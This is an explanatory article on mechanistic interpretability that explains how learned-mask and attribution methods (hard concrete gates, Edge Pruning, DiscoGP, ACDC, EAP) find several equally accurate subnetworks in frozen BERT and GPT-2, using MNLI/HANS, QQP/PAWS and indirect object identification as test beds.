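# Finding several equally accurate subnetworks inside one pretrained transformer, and what their differences show

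## What is a subnetwork of a pretrained transformer, and why look for more than one?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. A subnetwork of a trained transformer is the part that stays active when a researcher switches off the rest without changing any weights (the learned numbers that determine what the network computes). People look for subnetworks partly to reduce the computation a model needs and partly to understand the model, since a few dozen active parts are easier to study than the whole. Repeated searches rarely find the same subnetwork. Two runs of the same search on the same model, started with different random numbers, can return subnetworks that both do about as well as the full model on familiar test data but share few parts or behave differently on unfamiliar data. Anyone who wants to use a subnetwork to explain the model needs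 to know whether such a difference is a fact about the model or a by-product of the search.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Most work on subnetworks uses two small models, Google's BERT-base (2018) and OpenAI's GPT-2 small (2019). Both models use vectors of 768 numbers and have a stack of 12 blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer.

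An attention layer has 12 parallel heads. Each head moves information between positions by computing, for each token, how much weight to give to other tokens and then bringing in a weighted mixture of their contents. An MLP layer works on each token separately. It expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072, passes each of these through a simple nonlinear function, and compresses the result back to 768. The 3,072 intermediate values are the layer's neurons.

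No layer overwrites what came before it. Each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and the next layer takes that total as its input. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write this as

$$y_i = f_i\left(y_0 + y_1 + \dots + y_{i-1}\right)$$

where $y_0$ is the starting vector, $f_i$ is layer $i$ and $y_i$ is what that layer adds. (Both models also rescale the total at each layer, which the formula leaves out.) An attention layer's output is itself the sum of its heads' outputs, so a single head contributes one term to a long sum. One can take that term out and let everything else run.

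### Masks, sparsity and the choice of unit

A mask is a list of zeros and ones, with one entry for each part of the model that the researcher might remove. A 1 keeps the part and a 0 removes it. For heads, each entry multiplies the head's output. The full layer computes head 1 + head 2 + … + head 12, and the masked layer computes $z_1$·head 1 + $z_2$·head 2 + … + $z_{12}$·head 12, where $z_i$ is the mask entry for head $i$. Sparsity is the fraction of maskable parts that the mask removes, and density is the fraction it keeps.

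That fraction depends on what one counts. *Structured Pruning Learns Compact and Accurate Models* (Xia, Zhong and Chen, 2022) counts weights. *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) counts heads and MLP layers, each as one part. A model with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, or 156 parts. Removing 72 heads gives a sparsity of 46% when counting parts, but only about 17% when counting weights, because the attention layers hold only a third of the weights.

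| Unit | Number in a 12-layer, 12-head model | What a zero in the mask removes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention or MLP layer | 24 | Everything one layer adds to the residual stream |
| Attention head | 144 | One of the 12 terms in an attention layer's output |
| MLP neuron | 36,864 | One intermediate value in one MLP layer |
| Edge | 32,491 (on one way of counting) | One part's contribution to the input of one later part |
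| Single weight | About 85 million, without the embeddings | One number in one matrix |

Removing an edge means deleting one part's output from the input of a single later part, while all the other parts still receive it. This is possible because each part's input is a sum of earlier outputs. The number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of parts, and it also depends on how one draws the graph. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. Of these, 28,512 run from head to head, three for each pair, because a head has separate query, key and value inputs. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every token position its own copy of each part and counts about 593,000 edges for the same model on short sentences. A subnetwork defined by the edges it keeps for one task is called a circuit.

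Structured pruning removes whole heads or layers, while unstructured pruning removes single weights. Masks of different coarseness can be combined, so that a neuron is removed if either its own entry or its layer's entry is zero. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) applies masks of several sizes to GPT-2 small, using only 55,465 trainable parameters compared with the model's 124.5 million weights.

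Finer units allow smaller and more exact subnetworks, but they also give the search more freedom. Even masking only whole heads and MLP layers, 156 units in all, allows $2^{156}$ masks, or roughly $10^{47}$. A search can try only a tiny fraction of these, and several good ones could easily exist. Masking single weights gives so much freedom that the subnetwork may behave quite unlike the original model. *The Heuristic Core* masks heads and layers instead, both to avoid this and because the differences between two lists of heads can be interpreted to some extent.

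### What stands in for a removed part

Later layers are built to take a sum with a certain number of terms, so a removed output has to be replaced with something, even if only with a zero. Replacing a part's output in this way is called ablation, and there are three common replacements.

Suppose, to keep things to one number, that a head outputs 6 when the first name in a sentence is the right answer and 4 when the second name is, that both kinds of sentence are equally common, and that everything else in the residual stream adds up to 1. On a sentence of the first kind:

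| | Head's term | Total that the next part receives |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 6 | 7 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 1 |
| Mean ablation | 5 | 6 |
| Interchange ablation, with a sentence of the second kind | 4 | 5 |

In the full model, the next part only ever receives a total of 5 or 7, but under zero ablation it receives 1. If it needs at least 3 to respond at all, it now fails for a reason unrelated to names. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) object to zero ablation in *Interpretability in the Wild* because zero is an arbitrary value, later parts may rely on a head's average output as a constant, and the results were noisy in their experiments.

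Mean ablation keeps the constant 5 and erases what varies from sentence to sentence, so its effect depends heavily on which sentences go into the average. Wang and colleagues studied sentences in which one of two names occurs twice. Averaging over those sentences would have preserved the information that a name repeats, which is a clue to the answer, so they averaged over similar sentences with three unrelated names.

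Interchange ablation replaces the head's output with its output on an altered input. The next part receives totals like 5 in ordinary use, which is why Bhaskar and colleagues use interchange ablation for edge pruning. But a total of 5 also points to the wrong name. Mean ablation withholds information, whereas interchange ablation can supply contrary information that the rest of the subnetwork has to outweigh. One mask can thus define three different functions depending on the ablation, and a subnetwork that works under one ablation may not work under another.

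### Frozen, fine-tuned and retrained models

A transformer is pretrained on raw text, typically by learning to predict missing or following words. To use BERT on a particular task, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, add one output layer and train the whole network a little further on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. With GPT-2, a task can often be written as a sentence to continue, without any fine-tuning. A subnetwork of a fine-tuned model may therefore reflect what the model learned during fine-tuning, while a subnetwork of a model that is only pretrained reflects pretraining alone.

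Search methods also differ in whether they change the weights during and after the search. Xia and colleagues want fast models, so their method adjusts the weights along with the masks and then trains the pruned network until it stops improving. One of their networks keeps 4.4 million of BERT's 85 million weights, runs 12 times as fast, and scores 80.6% on a task where the full model gets 84.8%. But the remaining weights may have learned something new, so the result is better evidence of what a small network can do than of what BERT was doing. The same is true of "lottery tickets", sparse subnetworks that reach the full network's accuracy when trained on their own. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar and colleagues used the masks of Xia and colleagues but fine-tuned BERT first, froze it, and let the search change only the mask.

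Freezing the weights means that a subnetwork's success can't come from new learning in the weights, but it doesn't show whether the subnetwork is faithful to the model.

### The test beds

Showing that two subnetworks are equally good on familiar data but differ elsewhere requires two tests. An in-domain test is drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) test is built to differ from that data in a known way. Two such pairs of tests recur, and both target the shortcut of judging two sentences by the words they share.

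In MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), each example has a premise and a hypothesis, and the model must label the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. In one example, the premise "Finally she turned back to him" entails the hypothesis "She turned to him". A rule that answers "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise gets this right without using grammar. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found 2,158 MNLI training examples that support this rule and 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not the hypothesis, so a second shortcut about negation would handle them. Training on MNLI therefore puts little pressure on a model to learn anything better.

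The same three researchers built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to expose this. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model following the overlap rule would answer that it does. HANS has 30 templates with 1,000 examples each, covering the overlap rule and two narrower versions of it. Under the subsequence rule, a premise entails any unbroken run of its own words, and under the constituent rule, it entails any complete phrase or clause inside it. The rules give the right answer in only half of the templates. With two labels, entailment and non-entailment, guessing scores 50%. A model with no access to word order reached 72.4% on MNLI but close to zero on the HANS examples where the rules fail. On a sample of HANS, three linguists averaged 97% and crowdworkers 76%. The crowdworkers' errors fell about equally on both labels, so people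 find some examples hard, but not because they follow the shortcut.

QQP (Quora Question Pairs) consists of about 400,000 pairs of questions, and the task is to say whether the two questions in a pair are paraphrases. In about 1,000 pairs, both questions contain exactly the same words, and 80% of those pairs are paraphrases, so the overlap rule does well on them. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, wrote a program to swap words within sentences and had people check the results. A typical pair is "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?", which use the same words but differ in meaning. After fine-tuning on QQP, BERT scored 90.5% on QQP and 33.5% on the PAWS pairs made from it. Since 31.3% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, a model that always answered yes would do about as well. When Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data,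 BERT's score on PAWS rose to 85.0% with no loss on QQP, while a model that ignores word order improved only from 29.0% to 30.0% on PAWS. So BERT can use word order here, but training on QQP alone doesn't require it to.

In indirect object identification (IOI), the model reads an unfinished sentence that mentions two people and then repeats one of the names, and it has to continue with the other name. After "Mary and John were at the shop, and John handed a drink to", the right name is "Mary". GPT-2 small does this without fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues found that it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the same model's accuracy at 79.7%. The two figures measure different things, since a model can rank Mary above John but some other word above both. IOI has no standard OOD test set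 like HANS. It is useful because the answer is a single word, researchers can vary the names and wording at will, and Wang and colleagues have already described a circuit of 26 heads that others can compare with their own. That circuit includes "backup" heads, which copy the right name into the output only after the heads that normally do so have been ablated. Which parts appear to matter may therefore depend on which others are already missing.

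### A hundred fine-tunings of BERT

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) prompted much of the interest in equally accurate alternatives, though it did not use masks. It describes fine-tuning BERT on MNLI 100 times from the same pretrained weights, varying only the random starting weights of the added output layer and the order of the training examples.

On MNLI's held-out development set, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They also tended to make the same mistakes. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples, while two models of this accuracy with independent errors would agree on a little over 70%. Of the 9,815 examples, all 100 runs got 6,526 right and all 100 got 526 wrong.

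On HANS, nearly all runs did well on examples where the shortcuts give the right answer, but their accuracy varied where the shortcuts fail. It varied most on examples aimed at the overlap rule, where overall accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. The table gives the subcases with the widest spreads, along with the passive subcase, where no run did well. In every example, the first sentence does not entail the second.

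| Subcase | Example | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Overlap rule* | | | | |
| Subject-object swap | The senators mentioned the artist → The artist mentioned the senators | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors → The doctors saw the manager | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw → The banker called the tourists | 9% | 33% | 67% |
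| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists → The presidents saw the tourists | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| *Subsequence rule* | | | | |
| Prepositional phrase on subject | The managers near the scientist shouted → The scientist shouted | 0% | 12% | 35% |
| *Constituent rule* | | | | |
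| Clause under "unless" or "if" | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor → The senators ran | 14% | 41% | 70% |
| Clause under a verb | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker → The lawyer saw the banker | 2% | 17% | 42% |

In the seven remaining subcases where the shortcuts fail, no run got above 23%.

Each subcase has 1,000 sentences, so chance in the choice of sentences can explain only a point or two of the 66-point difference between runs. The better runs also didn't simply answer "non-entailment" more often across the board, since even the worst run scored 93% on the overlap examples where entailment is correct. Still, the variation is mostly between total failure and partial success. Guessing would score 50%, and the mean is below that in every row. Saying that one of these BERTs "generalises" means that it often avoids the shortcut in some constructions,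 not that it has mastered English syntax.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that training on MNLI has many equally attractive end points, and that small chance differences determine which one a run reaches. Later work lends this some support. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts that grouping the 100 models by their score on the overlap examples gives essentially the same two groups as grouping them by loss basin, a region of weight settings that one can cross without a rise in error. The models that follow the shortcut lie in a different basin from those that partly avoid it.

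All of this variety is between models, and the experiment doesn't show whether any single model contains more than one way of handling sentence pairs. Each run may have settled on one way and lost the rest. Or a single set of weights may support several ways at once, which together produce the full model's answers. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar and colleagues pruned one fine-tuned BERT repeatedly with different random seeds to test whether one model can contain the same variety found across a hundred separate models.

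## How does a search find a subnetwork while the weights stay frozen?

To prune one BERT many times, Bhaskar and colleagues had to solve the same problem many times over: among all the masks that remove a given share of the model, find one whose outputs stay as close as possible to the full model's. In their later work on Edge Pruning, Bhaskar and colleagues state this problem for edges, and it reads the same for heads:

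$$\min_{z}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D\big(p_{\text{full}}(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_{z}(y\mid x)\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{sparsity}(z)\ge c$$

Here $z$ is the mask, and $p_{\text{full}}$ and $p_z$ are the output probabilities of the full model and the subnetwork on an input $x$. $D$ measures the distance between $p_{\text{full}}$ and $p_z$, $c$ is the sparsity the researcher wants, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over the examples.

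Trying every mask would take too long. BERT-base's 144 heads alone allow $2^{144}$ masks, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about $7\times10^{26}$ years to test them all. Testing each head alone and keeping the best ones is quick but unreliable, since GPT-2's backup heads matter only once other heads have been removed. Most current methods therefore adjust all the mask entries together, improving them gradually, much as training improved the model's weights.

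### A gate that can be partly open

Gradient descent computes how much the error would change if each number rose slightly, then moves every number a little in the direction that lowers the error. This fails for a mask entry that can only be 0 or 1, because the entry can't change by a small amount.

The usual way round this comes from Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization*, who wanted to prune image classifiers during training. They replaced each mask entry with a random gate, governed by one learnable number, $\log\alpha$. At each training step the gate gets a fresh value:

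$$s=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u-\log(1-u)+\log\alpha}{\beta}\right),\qquad \bar{s}=1.2\,s-0.1,\qquad z=\min(1,\max(0,\bar{s}))$$

The number $u$ is drawn at random between 0 and 1, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The temperature $\beta$, which Louizos and colleagues set to 2/3, controls how strongly the values concentrate near 0 and 1. A sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1, so the second step stretches the range to −0.1 to 1.1, and the third sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Some draws then give exactly 0, some exactly 1, and the rest something in between. The resulting distribution is called "hard concrete".

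Published versions of the formula differ. In the Edge Pruning paper, Bhaskar and colleagues print $\sigma(\tfrac{2}{3}\log\tfrac{u}{1-u}+\log\alpha)$, where the temperature scales the noise but not $\log\alpha$. In the appendix of *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar and colleagues print the same expression without the first logarithm. That is almost certainly a misprint, because the noise could then only push a gate open. The placement of the temperature affects how often a draw is exactly 0 or 1. At $\log\alpha=0$, this happens in a third of draws with the form that Louizos and colleagues use, but in only about 5% with the Edge Pruning form as printed. All the numbers below use the form of Louizos and colleagues.

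Take a head whose gate currently has $\log\alpha=1$. Four possible draws give:

| Draw $u$ | $\log u-\log(1-u)$ | $s$ | After stretching | Gate $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −2.94 | 0.05 | −0.04 | 0 |
| 0.10 | −2.20 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.97 | 1.07 | 1 |

Over all possible draws, this gate is fully closed 7% of the time and fully open 35% of the time. A partly open gate mixes the head's real output with a replacement value. Under mean ablation, that value is the head's average output, so if the head outputs 6 and its average is 5, a gate of 0.88 passes on 0.88 × 6 + 0.12 × 5 = 5.88.

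Left to itself, the search would open every gate, since the full model matches itself perfectly. So the quantity to minimise also includes a charge for each gate that is not closed. The number of non-zero entries in a list is its $L_0$ norm, hence "$L_0$ regularisation". The actual count jumps from draw to draw, but its expected value is smooth, because the probability that a gate is at least partly open has a simple formula:

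$$P(z>0)=\sigma\!\left(\log\alpha-\beta\log\tfrac{0.1}{1.1}\right)\approx\sigma(\log\alpha+1.6)$$

At $\log\alpha=1$ this is 0.93. The search adds up these probabilities over all the gates and multiplies the sum by a weight $\lambda$.

Suppose that in one step the draw for this gate is $u=0.5$, and the error falls at a rate of 0.2 as the gate opens. Raising $\log\alpha$ opens the gate at a rate of 0.27, so it lowers the error at a rate of 0.2 × 0.27 = 0.054. It also raises the gate's probability of being open at a rate of 0.064, so with $\lambda=0.5$ the penalty rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.064 = 0.032. The error falls faster than the penalty rises, so $\log\alpha$ goes up. For a less useful head, where the error falls at a rate of only 0.05 as the gate opens, raising $\log\alpha$ lowers the error at a rate of 0.013. This is less than 0.032, so $\log\alpha$ goes down.

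After many such steps, the second head might reach $\log\alpha=-3$, where its gate opens in only 20% of draws. A draw of exactly 0 gives no slope, so only the draws that open the gate can show that the head has become worth keeping, perhaps because a similar head has closed.

Penalizing the number of open gates rather than the sum of their values also discourages half-open gates. Two gates with $\log\alpha=0$, each half open without the noise, have a combined penalty of 1.66, compared with 1.08 for one gate at 4 and another at −4. Louizos and colleagues trained the network's weights and gates together. With frozen weights, the search over BERT's heads and MLP layers learns only 156 numbers.

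### Reaching a chosen sparsity

With a fixed $\lambda$, one can't know in advance how many gates will close. That is awkward for anyone who wants to compare subnetworks of the same size. CoFi (short for coarse- and fine-grained), the pruning method of Xia and colleagues, deals with this by adding a term that pulls the current sparsity $S$ towards a target $T$:

$$\mathcal{L}_S=\lambda_1(T-S)+\lambda_2(T-S)^2$$

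Training adjusts the gates to lower this term and adjusts $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to raise it. If the target sparsity is 0.5 and the current sparsity is only 0.4, $\lambda_1$ keeps growing, which increases the pressure to close gates. If the sparsity overshoots to 0.55, $\lambda_1$ shrinks again. $\lambda_2$ can only grow, because the term's slope with respect to $\lambda_2$ is a square and so is never negative. This is called a Lagrangian method. CoFi applies it to gates on layers, heads and neurons at once, and Bhaskar and colleagues reused the same kind of gate and the Lagrangian term in *The Heuristic Core*.

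The target sparsity rises steadily from zero, because starting at a final value of 50% would force the search to close half the gates before it had identified which ones matter. In the BERT search for 50% sparsity, the target rose over the first 9,000 of 9,300 steps. Each search took about 90 minutes on one mid-range GPU.

This stage is sensitive to its settings. Changing the learning rate (the size of each step) by a factor of three made training unstable. When $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ moved too slowly, the sparsity stayed near zero until the target had reached about 15%, then jumped past the target, and the subnetwork lost much of its performance. When they moved too fast, the mask didn't have time to settle at intermediate sparsities. A poor subnetwork may therefore result from the settings, so finding one doesn't show that no better one existed.

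When the search ends, every gate has to become 0 or 1. Removing the noise first turns $\log\alpha=1$ into a gate value of 0.78 and $\log\alpha=-3$ into 0. A cut-off then sets the gates above it to 1 and the rest to 0. Bhaskar and colleagues tried cut-offs in steps of 0.05 and chose the one that came closest to the target sparsity. The chosen cut-off was 0.5 for the 50% subnetworks and 0.35 for the 70% ones. For edges, they use the average gate value as the share of gates to keep and search for the cut-off that keeps that share. This cut-off usually falls between 0.2 and 0.8. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* keeps any gate that is open more often than not.

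These rules can give different results. For example, a cut-off of 0.5 removes a gate with $\log\alpha=-1$, because its noise-free value is 0.22, but the other rule keeps it because it opens in 65% of draws. Rounding can also produce a final subnetwork that never ran during the search, so its accuracy has to be measured after rounding.

### Masks that are 0 or 1 at every step

DiscoGP, a method from Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, avoids partly open gates altogether. Each mask entry again has a learnable number, here $l$, and random noise:

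$$s=\sigma\!\left(\frac{l-\log\frac{\log U_1}{\log U_2}}{\tau}\right),\qquad m=\big[\mathbb{1}(s>0.5)-s\big]_{\text{detach}}+s$$

$U_1$ and $U_2$ are random draws between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is a temperature. The formula for the noise differs from the one in the hard concrete gate, but the distribution is the same. The noise is the difference of two Gumbel variables, which is why the construction is called Gumbel-sigmoid.

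The second formula is called the straight-through estimator. When the model runs, the two copies of $s$ cancel, and the mask entry is 1 if $s$ exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. When the software computes slopes, it treats the bracketed part as a constant, so only the last $s$ affects the slope. With $l=1$, a temperature of 2/3 and the noise from the second row of the table above, $s$ is 0.14. A hard concrete gate would let 7% of the head's output through. DiscoGP sets the mask entry to 0 and blocks the output entirely, but still adjusts $l$ as if the entry had been 0.14.

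The model that runs at each step is thus a real subnetwork, and the probability of keeping a part is $\sigma(l)$, which makes the sparsity penalty easy to write down. But the slopes are wrong because they describe a smooth function that the model isn't using. Louizos and colleagues rejected the straight-through estimator for this reason. DiscoGP still uses it to find subnetworks of GPT-2 small with about 2% of the weights and 2% of the edges that always prefer the right name in IOI, even though DiscoGP replaces everything else with zero. The published version of the paper, *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2025), introduces the name "sheaf" for a circuit that can stand alone like this.

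Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI used a close variant of this trick in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). Each mask entry is a step function of a learned number, and training uses the slope of a sigmoid because the step has no usable slope. They masked very small units, down to single neurons and single entries of the residual stream, mostly in models that they had trained to have few non-zero weights. They set an acceptable error on the task and searched for the smallest circuit that achieved it, rather than fixing the sparsity and searching for the best match. The search still left in a few nodes that made almost no difference, which they removed by hand before interpreting the circuits.

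### Masks on edges and on nodes

Masking edges raises a practical problem. In an ordinary transformer, all later parts read the same running total. If head A's output should reach head B but not head C, then B and C need different totals. In Edge Pruning, Bhaskar and colleagues therefore keep every earlier output separately and add them up anew for each reader:

$$y_i=f_i\Big(\sum_{j<i}\big[z_{ji}\,y_j+(1-z_{ji})\,\tilde{y}_j\big]\Big)$$

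The gate $z_{ji}$ belongs to the edge from part $j$ to part $i$, and $\tilde{y}_j$ is what part $j$ outputs on an altered input. The gate applies a gradual form of interchange ablation. At $z_{ji}=0.3$, part $i$ receives a mix of 30% of part $j$'s real output and 70% of its altered output. With edge gates alone, the search tended to get stuck at low sparsities, so Bhaskar and colleagues also gave each part a gate that can cut all its outgoing edges at once.

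Storing the outputs separately takes a lot of memory, because by the end of GPT-2 small there are 157 vectors per token instead of the usual one. Bhaskar and colleagues still ran Edge Pruning on CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million edges, using 32 high-end GPUs for about 35 hours per search. One of the resulting circuits kept 1,041 edges and scored 79.3% on a logic task where the full model scored 82%. Edge Pruning also exactly recovered the circuits in two tiny transformers, which were known in advance because a compiler had built the models from known programs.

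DiscoGP's edge masks have the same problem. Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, give a formula for the number of edges that yields 32,491 for GPT-2 small. Doubling both the number of blocks and the number of heads per block gives about 507,000, nearly 16 times as many. To fit speech models onto smaller GPUs, they left out some of the connections. On HuBERT, a speech encoder, one such omission barely changed accuracy at spotting keywords (from 91.4% to 91.1%) but lowered accuracy at telling consonants apart by about eight points (from 79.4% to 71.3%). The subnetworks a search can find therefore depend on which connections the researcher includes.

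Masking nodes avoids the problem, because a part that is switched off is off for every later part that uses its output, so the ordinary running total still works. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* uses this approach, with hard concrete gates on parts of several sizes. The model runs on the original and altered inputs side by side, and each gate blends its part's outputs from the two runs. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this search removed half of the MLP layers and 76% of the heads, while Edge Pruning kept every MLP layer and removed 43% of the heads. But Edge Pruning's circuit stayed closer to the full model, with a KL divergence of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for the node-pruned circuit. A node mask also doesn't show which of the remaining parts pass information to each other.

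### Removing edges one at a time, or scoring them all at once

Two older methods find a subnetwork without learning a mask. ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with the full model and works backwards from the output. It removes one edge at a time, measures how much the output changes, and leaves the edge out if the change is below a threshold. Edge Attribution Patching (EAP), from the same year, estimates the effect of removing each edge instead of testing it. It takes the slope of the error with respect to the edge's contribution and multiplies it by how much ablation would change that contribution. One pass scores every edge, and the researcher keeps the highest-scoring ones. A later variant, EAP-IG (integrated gradients), averages the slopes at several points between the altered and the original input.

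A toy example shows how the methods differ. Suppose edges A and B carry the same information to a component that needs only one of them. The component outputs min(1, $a+b$), where $a$ is 1 if edge A is present and 0 if not, and $b$ is defined the same way for edge B.

- ACDC removes A first, sees no change and leaves it out. Removing B now drops the output from 1 to 0, so B stays. Had it tested B first, A would have stayed.
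- EAP measures slopes in the full model, where $a+b=2$. The output is flat there, so both edges score zero. Dropping both leaves an output of 0.
- EAP-IG averages along the path from $a=b=0$ to $a=b=1$. The slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so each edge scores 0.5. It recognises both but can't tell that one would do.
- A learned mask is free to keep one and close the other, which gives the right output at the lowest cost. Random draws settle which one survives.

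So ACDC and a learned mask can each find a correct answer here, but neither gives any sign that there was a second one.

The methods differ greatly on real data. Bhaskar and colleagues compared three of them on IOI with 200 examples, at a sparsity of 96.6%. The table gives their times and KL divergences. The memory figures and the last two rows come from *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*. That paper's times for EAP and Edge Pruning match Bhaskar and colleagues' to the second, so they were probably copied rather than measured again, and times can be compared only roughly across rows.

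| Method | Time | Peak GPU memory | KL from full model | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 5.2 hours | – | 0.92 | Parts that matter only once others are gone |
| EAP | 21 seconds | 73 GB | 3.47 | Parts whose effect is flat near the full model |
| Edge Pruning | 46 minutes | 33 GB | 0.25 | Other circuits that would do as well |
| DiscoGP | 49 minutes | 18 GB | – | How the model spreads probability over other words |
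| Node masks | 6 minutes | 6 GB | – | Which surviving parts are connected |

A circuit that picked between the two names at random would have a KL divergence of about 0.69, so at this sparsity the circuits from ACDC and EAP did worse than guessing. This is possible under interchange ablation because the removed edges carry evidence for the wrong name. On simpler tasks, including a version of IOI with a single sentence template, the gaps were much smaller. EAP's large memory use is partly avoidable, because the tested version loaded the whole dataset at once.

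The gap in running time widens with more data. ACDC took more than twice as long with 400 examples as with 200, and with 100,000 it was too slow to run. At that size, EAP took 3.4 hours, while Edge Pruning, which uses a fixed number of steps, took 51 minutes and reached its best KL divergence, 0.20. The node-pruning paper reports that ACDC's running time grows with the square of the number of edges, but Bhaskar and colleagues report that it grows in proportion to the number of edges. The measured time supports proportional growth. ACDC took five hours for 32,491 edges, or about 0.6 seconds per edge, which is about how long one test per edge would take. Growth with the square would mean about a billion tests, far too many to run in five hours.

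*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* combines the approaches. Its method first uses slopes to pick out a promising part of the model, then runs edge pruning inside it. This makes it 46% faster than the baselines with no loss of faithfulness. But the second stage can't restore an edge that the first removed, so the method could still wrongly discard redundant edges like A and B.

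### Matching the model or getting the task right

All of these searches need a measure of success, and two are common. The first is the KL divergence between the full model's output probabilities and the subnetwork's:

$$D_{\text{KL}}=\sum_{v}p_{\text{full}}(v)\log\frac{p_{\text{full}}(v)}{p_{z}(v)}$$

The sum runs over every possible output $v$ (three labels for MNLI, about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2). The second is cross-entropy, $-\log p_z(\hat{y})$, which depends only on the probability the subnetwork gives to one chosen answer $\hat{y}$.

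The two measures can rank subnetworks in opposite orders. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.6, "John" 0.1 and "them" 0.3. Subnetwork P gives the same probabilities, while subnetwork Q gives 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01.

| | KL from full model | Cross-entropy on "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork P | 0 | 0.51 |
| Subnetwork Q | 0.96 | 0.02 |

A search that minimises KL divergence prefers P, and one that minimises cross-entropy prefers Q.

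Yu and colleagues argue for cross-entropy because a circuit for IOI only has to do IOI, and comparing its output with the full model's over the whole vocabulary penalizes it for losing unrelated abilities. DiscoGP uses this loss with the full model's top answer as $\hat{y}$. It adds a second term that pushes the complement, the rest of the model, towards giving all answers equal probability, so that nothing useful for the task stays outside the circuit.

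This is a reasonable choice for someone who wants to know which parts suffice for a task. It is a weaker one for someone who wants to know how the model does the task, because the model's hesitation between "Mary" and "them" is part of what needs explaining. The cost shows in the node-pruning paper's comparison. DiscoGP's circuit for IOI preferred the right name in 93% of sentences, but its KL divergence from the full model was 6.7, against 0.17 for Edge Pruning. (DiscoGP also uses zero ablation, so the objective may not account for all of the gap.)

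If $\hat{y}$ is the correct answer rather than the model's own, the subnetwork can be more accurate than the full model. Wei and colleagues found a circuit in the speech encoder Wav2Vec 2.0 that identified 81.2% of consonants in the test set, compared with 48.1% for the complete frozen encoder with a trained output layer. A circuit so much more accurate than the full model can hardly describe what the model was doing.

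Some searches use both measures. For example, the one in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* adds a penalty to the KL divergence whenever the right answer fails to beat the wrong one by a set margin. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar and colleagues used KL divergence alone, so their search rewarded a subnetwork for copying the full model's mistakes on MNLI as well as its correct answers. The search used no examples from HANS, so it could not reward a subnetwork for copying the full model's answers there.

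### Where two runs can part ways

With the model, the data and the settings all fixed, a learned-mask search can still end in different places. Chance enters at several points.

- The starting values of the gates may be random. Louizos and colleagues draw each $\log\alpha$ from a narrow bell curve.
- Every gate gets new noise at every step. Louizos and colleagues use a single draw for a whole batch of examples, which saves computation but makes each step noisier.
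- The examples arrive in random order, so early steps may favour heads that happen to suit the first few batches.
- Interchange ablation needs an altered input for each example, and Bhaskar and colleagues make one by swapping in names from another example picked at random.
- Some models switch off a random selection of their own values during training, a technique called dropout. Bhaskar and colleagues turned it off for Edge Pruning because it made the search too noisy.

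Small differences can grow because the gates depend on one another. If A and B are interchangeable and A's gate happens to open more in the first hundred steps, B becomes less useful, its gate begins to close, and A becomes indispensable. When Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with 12 seeds, the circuits had nearly the same sparsity and KL divergence but shared only some of their edges. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) penalise the reuse of edges to make runs differ more.

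ACDC and EAP use no randomness once the examples are fixed, so rerunning them gives the same circuit. This is not evidence that the circuit is the only one. In the toy case, ACDC would return B every time because it always tests A first.

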